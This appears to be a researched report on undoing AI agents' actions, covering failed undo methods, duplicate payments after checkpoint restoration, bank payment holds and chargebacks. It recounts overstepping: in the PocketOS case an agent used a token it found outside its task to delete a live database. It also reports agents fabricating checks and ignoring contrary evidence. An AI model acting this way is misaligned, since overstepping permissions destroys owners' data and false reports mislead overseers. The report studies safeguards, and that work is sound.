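Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, or roughly 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in its random sample. The calls came from agents that Anthropic's customers run on its models. Claude judged each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. An email to a customer, for example, counted as irreversible.

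The figure is low partly because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times in one task. Anthropic counted each call separately, so an agent that does its job in three calls, one of them a payment, hardly affects the total. By contrast, in the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, most of them customer service, their rules would have required approval for about 22% of calls, mainly because the effects were costly, difficult or impossible to undo.

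Claude also had no access to the systems behind the calls. Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on backups that the conversation may not mention, and some of the calls came from tests in which nothing real happened. Because the estimate is so low, small errors can change it substantially. If 1% of the calls that Claude judged reversible were in fact irreversible, the true share of irreversible calls would be 1.8%, more than twice the estimate.

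Even a perfect count of calls would not measure harm. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 1,000 calls in a week. Of these, 992 only read data or make restorable edits, seven send routine emails, and one pays $18,400 to the thief. Ten of the edits are wrong, and restoring each one costs $5 of a clerk's time, or $50 in all. The payment is 0.1% of the calls but more than 99% of the loss. The estimate does suggest that irreversible calls are rare enough, at least for coding agents, that a person could look at each one.

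### When a colleague has edited the file since

An action can be reversible in principle and still lack an undo that works. Waghmare and Sufi tested undo on short text files that an agent had edited. In some tests, a colleague then edited the file too. They compared three ways to remove the agent's edit. The simplest restores the whole file to its state before that edit. A more cautious method does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since. The third, a *three-way merge*, compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now, so the software can identify the agent's changes and remove only those.

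| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

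Each result was the same across all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had made edits. The merge kept that work in all eight, but in the four where both edits touched the same line, it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

A test that only compared the restored file with the saved copy would have given the first method a perfect score. Restoring a backup brings back the old state but doesn't keep other people's later work. If the agent changes a supplier's account number on Monday and a clerk adds a new phone number on Tuesday, restoring Monday morning's backup undoes the agent's change but also deletes the phone number. A longer undo window gives the owner more time to notice the mistake, but it also gives colleagues more time to do work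 that a full restoration would destroy.

### Undo commands that undo the wrong thing

The same problem occurred in Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their files. The usual undo command moves the project back one version. Waghmare and Sufi found that this worked when the agent's version was still the latest. When a colleague had saved another version on top, the command removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work was recoverable. A guard that first checked whether the agent's version was still the latest blocked the undo.

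Undo also failed, less visibly, when the agent made its commit while Git was partway through merging two lines of work. It restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was unfinished. Because the project looked right, a programmer who carried on from there might not have noticed the loss. Waghmare and Sufi's registry had classed the commit tool as exactly restorable.

In SQLite, the agent created a table and the undo deleted it. This worked unless a colleague had added a row in the meantime, because the undo deleted that row too, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Updates to existing rows could not be cancelled, because SQLite can only cancel a transaction that is still open and the tool committed each update before reporting back to the agent.

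In the browser tests, Waghmare and Sufi examined whether a half-written message could be recovered after an agent closed its tab. They tried five kinds of text box, including a plain one, one with formatting and one that saved every keystroke on the user's computer. Reopening the closed tab restored the exact text in four of the five boxes in Chromium and Firefox, but only in the keystroke-saving box in Safari. The formatted box came back empty in all three browsers. Opening the page's address afresh made no difference in Safari but was worse in Chromium and Firefox, where only the keystroke-saving box kept the final text. The browsers ran under somewhat different conditions, so the comparison may be unfair to Safari.

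Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, usually with two examples of each, so the results do not give a failure rate. They show that an undo command can run without an error and still lose something. An owner relying on undo has to test it on data that other people are changing at the same time.

### An agent that pays twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm, because it erases the agent's record of recent payments without reversing them. Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays a supplier $500, and the program crashes before it saves the receipt. The software returns the agent to its last checkpoint, just before the payment. The model's input doesn't mention the payment, so the model requests it again.

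Payment services usually prevent repeat payments by giving each request a unique reference number. If a program sends the same request twice under the same number, the bank recognises the duplicate and pays once. This works for ordinary software, which resends exactly what it sent before. But a language model writes its request afresh and may make up a new number, in which case the bank has no reason to suspect a duplicate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that turning off the model's random sampling does not solve this, because rounding differences in the chips that run the model can still change its output.

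Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which it was restored from a checkpoint, and never in the ten trials without a restoration. They deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result doesn't show how often double payment happens in practice, but it does show that rejecting repeated reference numbers, the usual safeguard, can fail completely. A dishonest supplier that runs one of the agent's tools might even deliberately cause a crash that leads to a restoration.

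Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can also weaken an approval gate. If the agent uses a manager's one-time approval and then returns to a checkpoint from before it was used, it has the approval again. In both of Zheng and colleagues' trials, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

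ACRFence, their proposed remedy, sits between the agent and its tools. For each irreversible call it records the tool's name, the details the agent filled in, the point in the run at which the call occurred, and the response. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new call with this record. It ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. What happens next depends on the comparison:

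| New call after the restoration | What ACRFence does |
|---|---|
| Same purpose as an earlier call | Returns the old receipt without paying again |
| Different purpose, such as another recipient | Blocks the call and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the run |
| Reuse of a one-time approval | Tells the agent, before it tries, that the approval is spent |

If the wholesaler owes the same supplier two payments of $500, the comparing model might mistake the second for a repeat of the first, leaving the supplier underpaid. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence when they published, and they accept that an attacker might fool the model. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which measures how five agent frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, describes their evidence as a proof of concept plus a survey of reported problems. It also supplies a working repair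 of the same general kind. Cordon's method seems safer where it is available, because ordinary software gives each payment its key and the model cannot invent a new one. The software must store the key where a restoration won't erase it.

Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reports, across twelve frameworks and coding tools, of tool calls running twice or leaving unwanted effects behind. In some cases agents sent emails again or a retry charged customers twice. None of the twelve guaranteed that an action would run exactly once. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, also examined twelve systems and found no general mechanism for tying a checkpoint to the agent's effects on the outside world. They cite a company survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. That suggests a large demand for undo, but it doesn't show how often undo works, because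 a respondent who reversed one action and failed to reverse five others would count towards the 79%.

Few researchers have measured how often rollback fails, which may be partly because the capability is so rare. In their survey of long-running agents, Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database with one command in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while he was still trying to recover the data.

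The agent was doing routine work in a *staging* environment, a separate copy of the system for tests. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a database. It had no permission to do this, so it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, not knowing that it also gave full control over everything PocketOS kept with Railway, its hosting company. The volume that the agent deleted held the live database. Asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the facts, but the model produced this explanation afterwards, so it may not reflect how it chose the command.

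Railway deleted the volume immediately because the agent used its API, which is meant for other programs and had no undo window for this action. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind.

According to Crane, Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted them too. He quotes a warning about this from Railway's documentation. The newest backup he could still reach was three months old. Railway's account differs slightly. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion also spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the website. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. He does not say which copy Railway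 eventually used to restore the data.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the PocketOS database but were still paying, because the payment company Stripe had its own list.

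Crane announced on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

Undo had worked by Monday, but the rental companies needed the data on Saturday. The data existed all along, but only Railway could get at it, and Railway had made no promise about how long that would take. The recovery probably also raised the problem from the file tests. The restored database can't have contained anything later than Friday, and the rental companies had been taking bookings on the old one all weekend, so somebody presumably had to combine the two.

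### What Railway changed

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that it would now keep volumes for 48 hours after deletions through the API as well. According to Abdelwahab, it also delays deleting the backups. This would very likely have spared PocketOS the weekend's disruption, since Crane knew about the loss within minutes and could have cancelled the deletion himself.

Railway also promised to make each token's permissions clearer. Crane had complained that customers could not limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed, but that customers who took the easiest route got the broadest one.

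Whether a 48-hour undo window works still depends on the steps needed to restore the data. In shawn-gay's *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a customer who had deleted the wrong volume asks Railway's forum for help, and the company's support bot replies that the account holder has been emailed a restoration link. If nobody reads that inbox over a weekend, the window can close before anyone uses the link. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, an anonymous customer reconnects a deleted volume to a service but cannot get the data out. The customer may have made a mistake, and the volume held only test data.

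The PocketOS story also shows why counts of AI incidents need care. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. In Crane's own post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for an answer, and by then his customers were already working with the old backup. A recovery software company that counts incidents from news stories will repeat errors like this one. Its count will also leave out most successes, because quick restorations rarely make the news. Such counts can help readers find cases worth studying, but they can't show what share of deletions people manage to undo.

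### A website and a television season

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"; Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands on its own. One of those commands compares two versions of a database's structure, using a scratch database that it empties first. The agent gave it the live database as the scratch database.

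The command reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. It then rebuilt them from an outdated plan, so two tables missing from the plan disappeared altogether. The agent stopped and told the developer what it had done. Most of the data could be recovered from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill it. The recovery was a partial success, and the consequences were small because nobody's business depended on the site. A reviewer might well have approved the command, because a comparison sounds harmless.

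In a worse case, the production company Mastiff reportedly lost the finished edit of a whole season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources blamed an AI agent that Mastiff had let into its server. The programme director at the broadcaster, TV4, instead blamed human error and said the agent had not acted on its own, though she did not clearly rule out that AI was involved.

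Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can repeat about a year's work and edit the season again, but TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. Whoever deleted the files, the loss was so large because Mastiff didn't find out that its backup didn't work until it needed the backup.

In all three cases, the damage depended less on what the agent did than on which copies survived. PocketOS lost a weekend because its usable copy was three months old and it couldn't get to the good one. The website's developer had an incomplete copy, and Mastiff had no copy of the finished edit. To find out beforehand whether it could recover, a company can restore a backup to a spare machine every month or so and time it. It should also make sure that the agent's login cannot delete the backup.

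### What no restoration reaches

Even a perfect backup cannot reverse some effects. If an agent posts a confidential price list on a public website, the company can delete the page within a minute, but anyone who has read it still knows the prices. A leaked password is a little easier to deal with because the company can change it to stop further use, but the company cannot take back anything copied while the old password worked.

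Undo also cannot reverse physical harm. Anthropic's list of the riskiest groups of calls in its sample includes instructions to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Anthropic could not tell which calls were only simulations, so there may have been no real containers. But if a robot dropped a real one, a record of its earlier position would not help anyone injured nearby.

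Outsiders also act on what an agent does before anybody reverses it. A motorist who found no booking at the rental desk on Saturday may have hired a car elsewhere, and the recovery on Monday did not bring that customer back. If the wholesaler's agent cancels an order for coffee machines by mistake, the clerk can reinstate it an hour later, but by then the supplier may have sold the machines to someone else. The harm depends on how quickly other people respond, which the wholesaler can't control.

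In the invoice fraud, the thief keeps the list of open invoices no matter what the wholesaler restores. The wholesaler can warn the suppliers named on the list and check the next few payments to them by phone, but the thief can still use it to write a more convincing email next time.

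## Whether mistakes are noticed before the undo window closes

A deleted database is hard to miss, and the founder of PocketOS contacted his hosting company within ten minutes after his was deleted. A payment to the wrong account causes no outage or error message. In the invoice fraud, the wholesaler would probably find out when the real supplier asked for its money, perhaps ten days after the due date. The five banking days allowed for an ACH reversal would be over by then, so even a reversal process that worked well would not help.

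An owner therefore needs to know who is likely to notice a mistake, and how soon. The agent that made the mistake seems well placed to notice it, because it is still working and its input contains the record of the task so far.

### Evidence that agents ignored

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traces how errors spread through 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that the agents had to research online. For each run, the team looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and anything in between that contradicted the error.

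In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. A 100-step run with those medians would have an error at about step 18 and a visible failure at about step 85. Of the 95 errors, 40 were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information, and 25 were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had made.

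In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of the 68. In another 60 (88%), an agent received the evidence but either never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

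An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the system responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back.

Even if the agent had noticed its error, undo would not always have worked. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, false information had already reached memory shared by several agents.

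An owner who reads only the final answer may not notice that a run has failed. In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to notice a mistake, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that notices and repairs its error often finishes the task, so its run is left out. Some agents in the sample had repaired one error before a different one caused the run to fail. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so newer models may do better. None of the runs changed an outside system the way a payment would.

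An AI model, Claude, also did the annotation, reading each run and filling in a form with 38 fields. The team has not measured how often a person would agree with its answers. In 59% of the 88 runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that human labellers had marked as decisive. Perfect agreement was unlikely because Claude and the labellers used slightly different definitions. Claude's judgement about whether a restoration would have worked is harder to check, because nobody reran the agents.

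The study still gives an owner good reason not to rely on an agent to find its own mistakes. In 70 runs, Claude judged that a separate checker could have caught the error by reading the evidence the working agents ignored. For the wholesaler, such a checker might read the agent's log each evening and flag any payment to an account number that arrived by email.

### Delays on bank transfers

Banks have a similar problem with *authorised push payment* fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. Victims have no reason to cancel a payment they think is legitimate. Several countries have therefore slowed some transfers, hoping that the payer or the bank will notice the fraud before the money leaves the account.

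Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has been dishonest, so it can't hold a payment just because it is unusual. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. If an order arrives on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to form its suspicion and until the end of Friday to investigate.

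The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It must also tell the payer why it is suspicious, unless the law forbids this or it suspects the payer too, so the payer usually gets new information as well as more time. The bank may also try to talk the payer out of the payment. Some firms had asked the FCA to make this clear, because a victim who trusts the fraudster might otherwise send the money through another bank.

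During the delay, an honest payer's money stays in the account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it. The bank owes the payer any resulting late fees, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. Larger companies can agree with their bank to opt out of the rule, so a company should check whether it is covered before letting an agent pay from its account.

*Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), a notice from the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), describes a fixed rule that seven large banks adopted that month for accounts with at least S$50,000. If an online transfer would bring withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with any later transfers. For example, if a customer with S$60,000 sends S$20,000 in the morning and S$15,000 in the afternoon, the morning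 payment goes through, but the bank stops the afternoon one because it would bring the total to S$35,000. If the bank holds the payment rather than rejecting it, the customer has a day to cancel before the bank sends it automatically.

The rules behind the hold let banks choose what happens when a customer doesn't respond. According to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, a bank can block the payment until the customer confirms it, or it can notify the customer and block or hold the payment for 24 hours. If the customer doesn't respond because they are asleep or still believe the scammer, waiting for confirmation keeps the money in the account, while a hold with automatic release lets it go. Anyone who sets up an outbox for an agent has the same choice. An outbox that releases its contents every evening unless somebody objects protects the owner only on days when somebody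 checks it.

India's central bank, the RBI, considered a shorter delay on far more payments. Its *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed a one-hour hold on transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more by individuals and small firms, excluding payments to merchants. The payer could cancel within the hour for any reason. Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value, so exempting smaller transfers would reduce protection only slightly.

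The RBI argued that fraudsters depend on urgency and that an hour's pause would weaken their influence over the victim. But payers could exempt a particular payment or payee from the delay, and the RBI foresaw that a fraudster on the phone could talk them into doing so.

By November the RBI had reportedly dropped the compulsory hour. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) describes the replacement, in which someone the customer trusts approves the transfer. Jagran (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, adds that this person would have one hour to approve and that the rules would start in 2027. The proposal changed from an undo window to four-eyes control. A victim may still believe the fraudster an hour later, but a trusted person who has never spoken to the fraudster is more likely to recognise the fraud. But a legitimate transfer has to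 wait if the trusted person doesn't answer the phone.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Length | If the payer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud against the payer | Up to the end of the fourth business day | The bank decides whether to pay or refuse |
| Singapore, since October 2025 | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours | 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the payment | The bank sends a held payment |
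| India, proposed in April 2026 and since dropped | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more | One hour | The bank sends the payment |

Other delays start with a change to the account. According to the RBI, Singapore's banks must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer sets up banking on a new device, resets important login details or pays someone for the first time. Swedish banks announced cooling-off periods in May 2024, with each bank designing its own. A similar delay after a change to a supplier's account number would suit the wholesaler well and hold up very few payments.

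A hold on the receiving account can help a victim who notices only after paying, provided the thief hasn't yet moved the money on. India's final rules on such holds take effect on 1 July 2027, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). They will let banks freeze money or whole accounts that the banks link to suspected fraud. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reported in September that the draft let a bank act immediately and then gave the account holder 20 days to explain the payment.

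### Did the delays reduce losses?

There seems to be no published estimate of how much any of these delays reduces fraud on its own. The FCA told banks to record the length of each delay and whether they eventually made the payment, but its guidance came out only weeks after the rule took effect, too early to include results.

*Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports that scam victims in Singapore lost S$410.6 million in those six months, 18% less than the S$500.2 million lost a year earlier. The 24-hour hold began between the two periods. But the police credit other measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to act against scams on their platforms, and scam cases were already falling before the hold began.

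The number of cases fell by about 14%, from 19,644 to 16,821, while the average loss per case fell only about 4%, from roughly S$25,500 to S$24,400. A rule against emptying large accounts should mainly reduce the size of losses, so most of the improvement probably had other causes. This comparison isn't conclusive, because victims may never report a case if a hold prevents the loss altogether. The S$78 million in losses that banks said they had averted in early 2025 isn't evidence of the hold's effect either, since it predates the hold.

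It is equally unclear how much these checks burden honest customers. *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from MAS, Singapore's central bank, says that a "substantial number" of the payments banks flag are legitimate, but gives no figure. ABS's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) says a bank may hold a customer's transfer to their own account elsewhere because it can't tell who owns that account. Customers can't approve a payee in advance, although regular payments and many bills are exempt. One customer soon asked for an exemption for transfers between a person's own accounts, and a reply on Mondo Visione, a financial news site, said only that banks would refine the rule over time.

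More time may do little for someone who is still under the scammer's influence, and about eight in ten of Singapore's scam victims in early 2026 sent the money themselves. A warning from the police or a bank may help more. In September and October 2026, police and four banks sent over 27,000 text messages to more than 15,000 customers and disrupted over 900 scam attempts, according to AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026). They estimated that this prevented more than S$35 million in losses. An operation earlier in the year averted an estimated S$38 million in losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026).

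The autumn operation disrupted about six attempts for every 100 customers who received a message. The other customers may have received false alarms, ignored the warning, or already lost their money. Some victims don't believe even the police. NTU (2025), a Singapore university, describes orders that let the authorities suspend transfers from a victim's account for up to 30 days, with up to five extensions, while leaving the victim enough to live on.

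If a company's bank sends the warning to an inbox that an AI agent handles, the agent may confirm the payment based on the same forged email that prompted it. The warning has to reach a person, preferably one who can phone the supplier.

### Gates and undo on the same scale

How much harm undo can prevent depends partly on how often people notice mistakes in time. Let r be the share of harm that comes from reversible actions, d the share of that harm that people notice in time, and u the share of the noticed harm that they manage to reverse. Undo then removes a share r × d × u of the total harm, while an approval gate stops a share g before it happens.

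Let q be the chance that an action would do harm, and L the average loss when it does. If the gate costs c per action and undo costs k, the net benefit of the gate is qLg − c, and that of undo is qLrdu − k. Undo is better when

qL(rdu − g) > k − c

No good measurements of r, d and u exist for the same set of agents, so these values are only illustrative. If r is 0.8, d is 0.6 and u is 0.9, undo removes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432, or about 43%, of the harm. For the gate, two values come from Anthropic's August experiment, in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and a classifier stopped 89%.

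Suppose one action in 1,000 would do harm, and the average loss from a harmful action is $500. The expected loss, qL, is then 50 cents per action.

| Protection | Share of harm prevented | Saving per action, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 13.6% | 6.8 cents |
| Undo | 43.2% | 21.6 cents |
| Classifier | 89% | 44.5 cents |

If a person earning $30 an hour spends ten seconds on each request, human approval costs 8.3 cents per action, which is more than it saves. Undo is a better choice than approval unless it costs at least 14.8 cents more per action. It is a better choice than the classifier only if it costs at least 22.9 cents less, which is unlikely because undo also costs something and a classifier's check takes no human time.

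These results depend heavily on d. With the same r and u, undo matches human approval if somebody notices just 19% of the reversible harm in time. Undo can't match the classifier even if people notice and reverse all the reversible harm, because a fifth of the harm in this example is irreversible.

The value of r has to reflect money lost, because a count of actions can be very misleading. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls in a week, more than 99% of the calls were harmless or reversible, but the payment to the thief caused nearly all the loss, so r is only about 0.3%. Undo could hardly have reduced that loss, while a phone call to the supplier could have prevented nearly all of it. The gate figures have the same weakness, because they are based on the number of commands, not on how much damage each would have done.

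### When the gate and undo fail together

An owner can also put undo behind a gate. If the actions that the classifier misses are no harder to undo than other harmful actions, the share of harm that remains is

(1 − g)(1 − rdu) = 0.11 × 0.568 ≈ 0.06

or 6%. If everything the classifier misses is also beyond undo, 11% remains and undo adds nothing. Even in the better case, undo is worth much less behind a good gate. It saves about 2.4 cents per action instead of 21.6, because the classifier has already stopped most of the mistakes that undo would have repaired.

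Michael Chen, who proposed the layer that turns an agent's emails into drafts, discusses a simpler formula. If monitoring catches a bad action with probability p, and a fraction r of actions are reversible, one might expect the remaining risk to be proportional to (1 − p)(1 − r), which is 2.2% when p is 0.89 and r is 0.8. This is lower than 6% because the formula assumes that somebody notices and reverses every reversible mistake. A person who reviews each draft before release might come close to that, but an owner who relies on spotting damage afterwards will not.

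Chen says the formula isn't quite right, because the actions that are hardest to catch may also be the hardest to undo. An attacker who knows which actions the owner can reverse will choose others. The thief in the invoice fraud asked for a bank transfer rather than a card payment, which the wholesaler could have disputed for months. If 80% of an agent's harmful mistakes are reversible but attackers use only irreversible actions, r is zero for attacks, and an owner who relies on the average of 0.8 will overestimate how many attacks can be undone.

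He replies that removing irreversible actions still leaves the attacker with fewer options and makes the rest easier to monitor. For instance, if an agent can send money only through one payment tool, a clerk can watch that tool closely. He accepts that someone needs to demonstrate the benefit. The benefit also depends on the owner finding every irreversible route, since an attacker needs only one that the owner missed.

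An approval gate and an undo window can fail together, even without an attacker, if both rely on the same information. If the gate checks payments against a supplier's altered record, a clerk who checks Friday's bank statement against that record will find nothing wrong either. So people may notice 60% of reversible harm overall but far less of the harm that gets past a gate.

| What the classifier's misses are like | Share of them that undo repairs | Share of all harm that remains |
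|---|---|---|
| The same as other harmful actions | 43% | 6.2% |
| People notice 10% in time instead of 60% | 7% | 10.2% |
| All irreversible | 0% | 11% |
| 95% reversible instead of 80% | 51% | 5.4% |

The last row shows that the relation can also help the owner. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, doesn't check edits to project files, which a programmer can restore. A gate designed this way misses a larger number of harmful actions, but undo can repair most of the extra misses.

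Anyone reviewing payments during the undo window should therefore use information that wasn't available at the approval gate. When an account number changes, the wholesaler's software could notify the supplier at the contact address on file before the change. The real supplier would then learn of the false number on Monday and could call the wholesaler two days before the $18,400 was due.

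## Who pays for reversal, and whether it invites carelessness or abuse

If the wholesaler had paid the thief by card, its refund would probably have come from the thief's acquirer, not from the thief. Reversal often moves the loss to a bank, seller or insurer in this way. That company has a reason to prevent future losses, but the person who gets the refund has less reason to be careful.

### Rollbacks and insurance terms

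*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes *rollbacks*, systems that void or undo an agent's actions and let people request this. Two people might let their agents trade on condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. They could then accept deals that would otherwise seem too risky.

Chan and colleagues expect some sellers to resist rollbacks because they make sales less certain. An online shop that takes 1,000 orders a month can stock goods for 950 if buyers reliably cancel about 50, but it has to guess how much to stock if they cancel ten one month and 300 the next because a popular agent has started ordering the wrong sizes. Reviewing rollback requests also takes staff or computing time. Where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, governments could encourage rollbacks, much as US law lets consumers dispute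 fraudulent credit card charges.

Chan and colleagues also worry about *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Developers might put less work into oversight tools, and users might stop watching their agents. They suggest borrowing terms from insurance, so that users could pay a *premium* (a regular fee), a *deductible* (the first part of each loss) or a *co-payment* (a share of each loss).

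The size of these payments matters. Suppose an agent makes five mistaken purchases a year, each costing $200, and its owner could prevent three of them with $200 worth of supervision.

| Refund terms | Owner's yearly cost without supervision | Owner's yearly cost with supervision | Does supervision pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refunds | $1,000 | $600 | Yes |
| Full refunds | $0 | $200 | No |
| Full refunds for a $150 premium | $150 | $350 | No |
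| $50 deductible | $250 | $300 | No |
| $100 deductible | $500 | $400 | Yes |
| 20% co-payment | $200 | $280 | No |
| 40% co-payment | $400 | $360 | Yes |

Supervision costs $200 and prevents $600 of losses, so it is worthwhile overall. But the owner will pay for it only if the deductible is above about $67 or the co-payment is above a third. A flat premium doesn't affect care, because the owner pays it either way. To encourage care, the premium would have to rise after each claim or depend on the agent's reliability, a possibility that Chan and colleagues leave open. These charges fall on the user, so a developer whose model keeps ordering the wrong goods pays nothing unless it has to contribute to the refunds.

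### How many card disputes are false?

Cardholders have long had a right to reverse payments, and they seldom use it. Visa (2026) reports that it processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. It handles well over 200 billion payments a year, so fewer than one in 1,800 leads to a dispute. At that rate, most sellers can plan their stock fairly easily. Agents might make disputes more common or less predictable, but the uncertainty that Chan and colleagues describe has not stopped shops from taking cards.

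Abuse is harder to measure. The industry calls it *first-party fraud* when cardholders dispute purchases they know they made. The best recent figures come from *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (Mattei and van Wezel, 2025), a report by the research firm Datos Insights that Visa publishes on its website. Banks reported that 14% of the chargebacks they started were false, and merchants put the share at 21%. The banks' figure comes from only 18 institutions.

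An earlier survey, reported in PaymentsJournal's *Understanding First Party Fraud Chargebacks* (2022), found a wider gap. Banks estimated that 10% of chargebacks were false, while merchants estimated 23% in the United States and 40% in Britain.

These figures vary mainly because nobody records whether a cardholder was lying. Suppose a man disputes a $30 charge because he doesn't recognise the company name on his statement, but the charge was for a game his daughter bought. His bank records an unauthorised payment, because that is what he reported. The merchant can prove that someone in his home played the game, and may call the dispute a fraud, although the man made an honest mistake. US merchants in the 2022 survey blamed such confusion for 58% of their chargebacks, and banks gave estimates between 10% and 39%.

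Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that cardholders alleged fraud in about half of chargebacks and that merchants paid for 70% to 80% of all chargebacks. Their figures don't show how many of the allegations were true.

Surveys of cardholders don't settle the matter either. In Mattei and van Wezel's survey, about 10% of people in the United States and Britain and 16% in Singapore said they had disputed a purchase of their own because they couldn't or didn't want to pay for it. A further 8% to 15% said they had done so by mistake. Some people presumably lied. The survey also asked whether people had *ever* done this, so its results can't be compared with a share of one year's disputes. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025, updated June 2026) reports that 48% of consumers have disputed a genuine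 charge by mistake. That is several times the share in the other survey, so the results probably depend heavily on how the question is worded.

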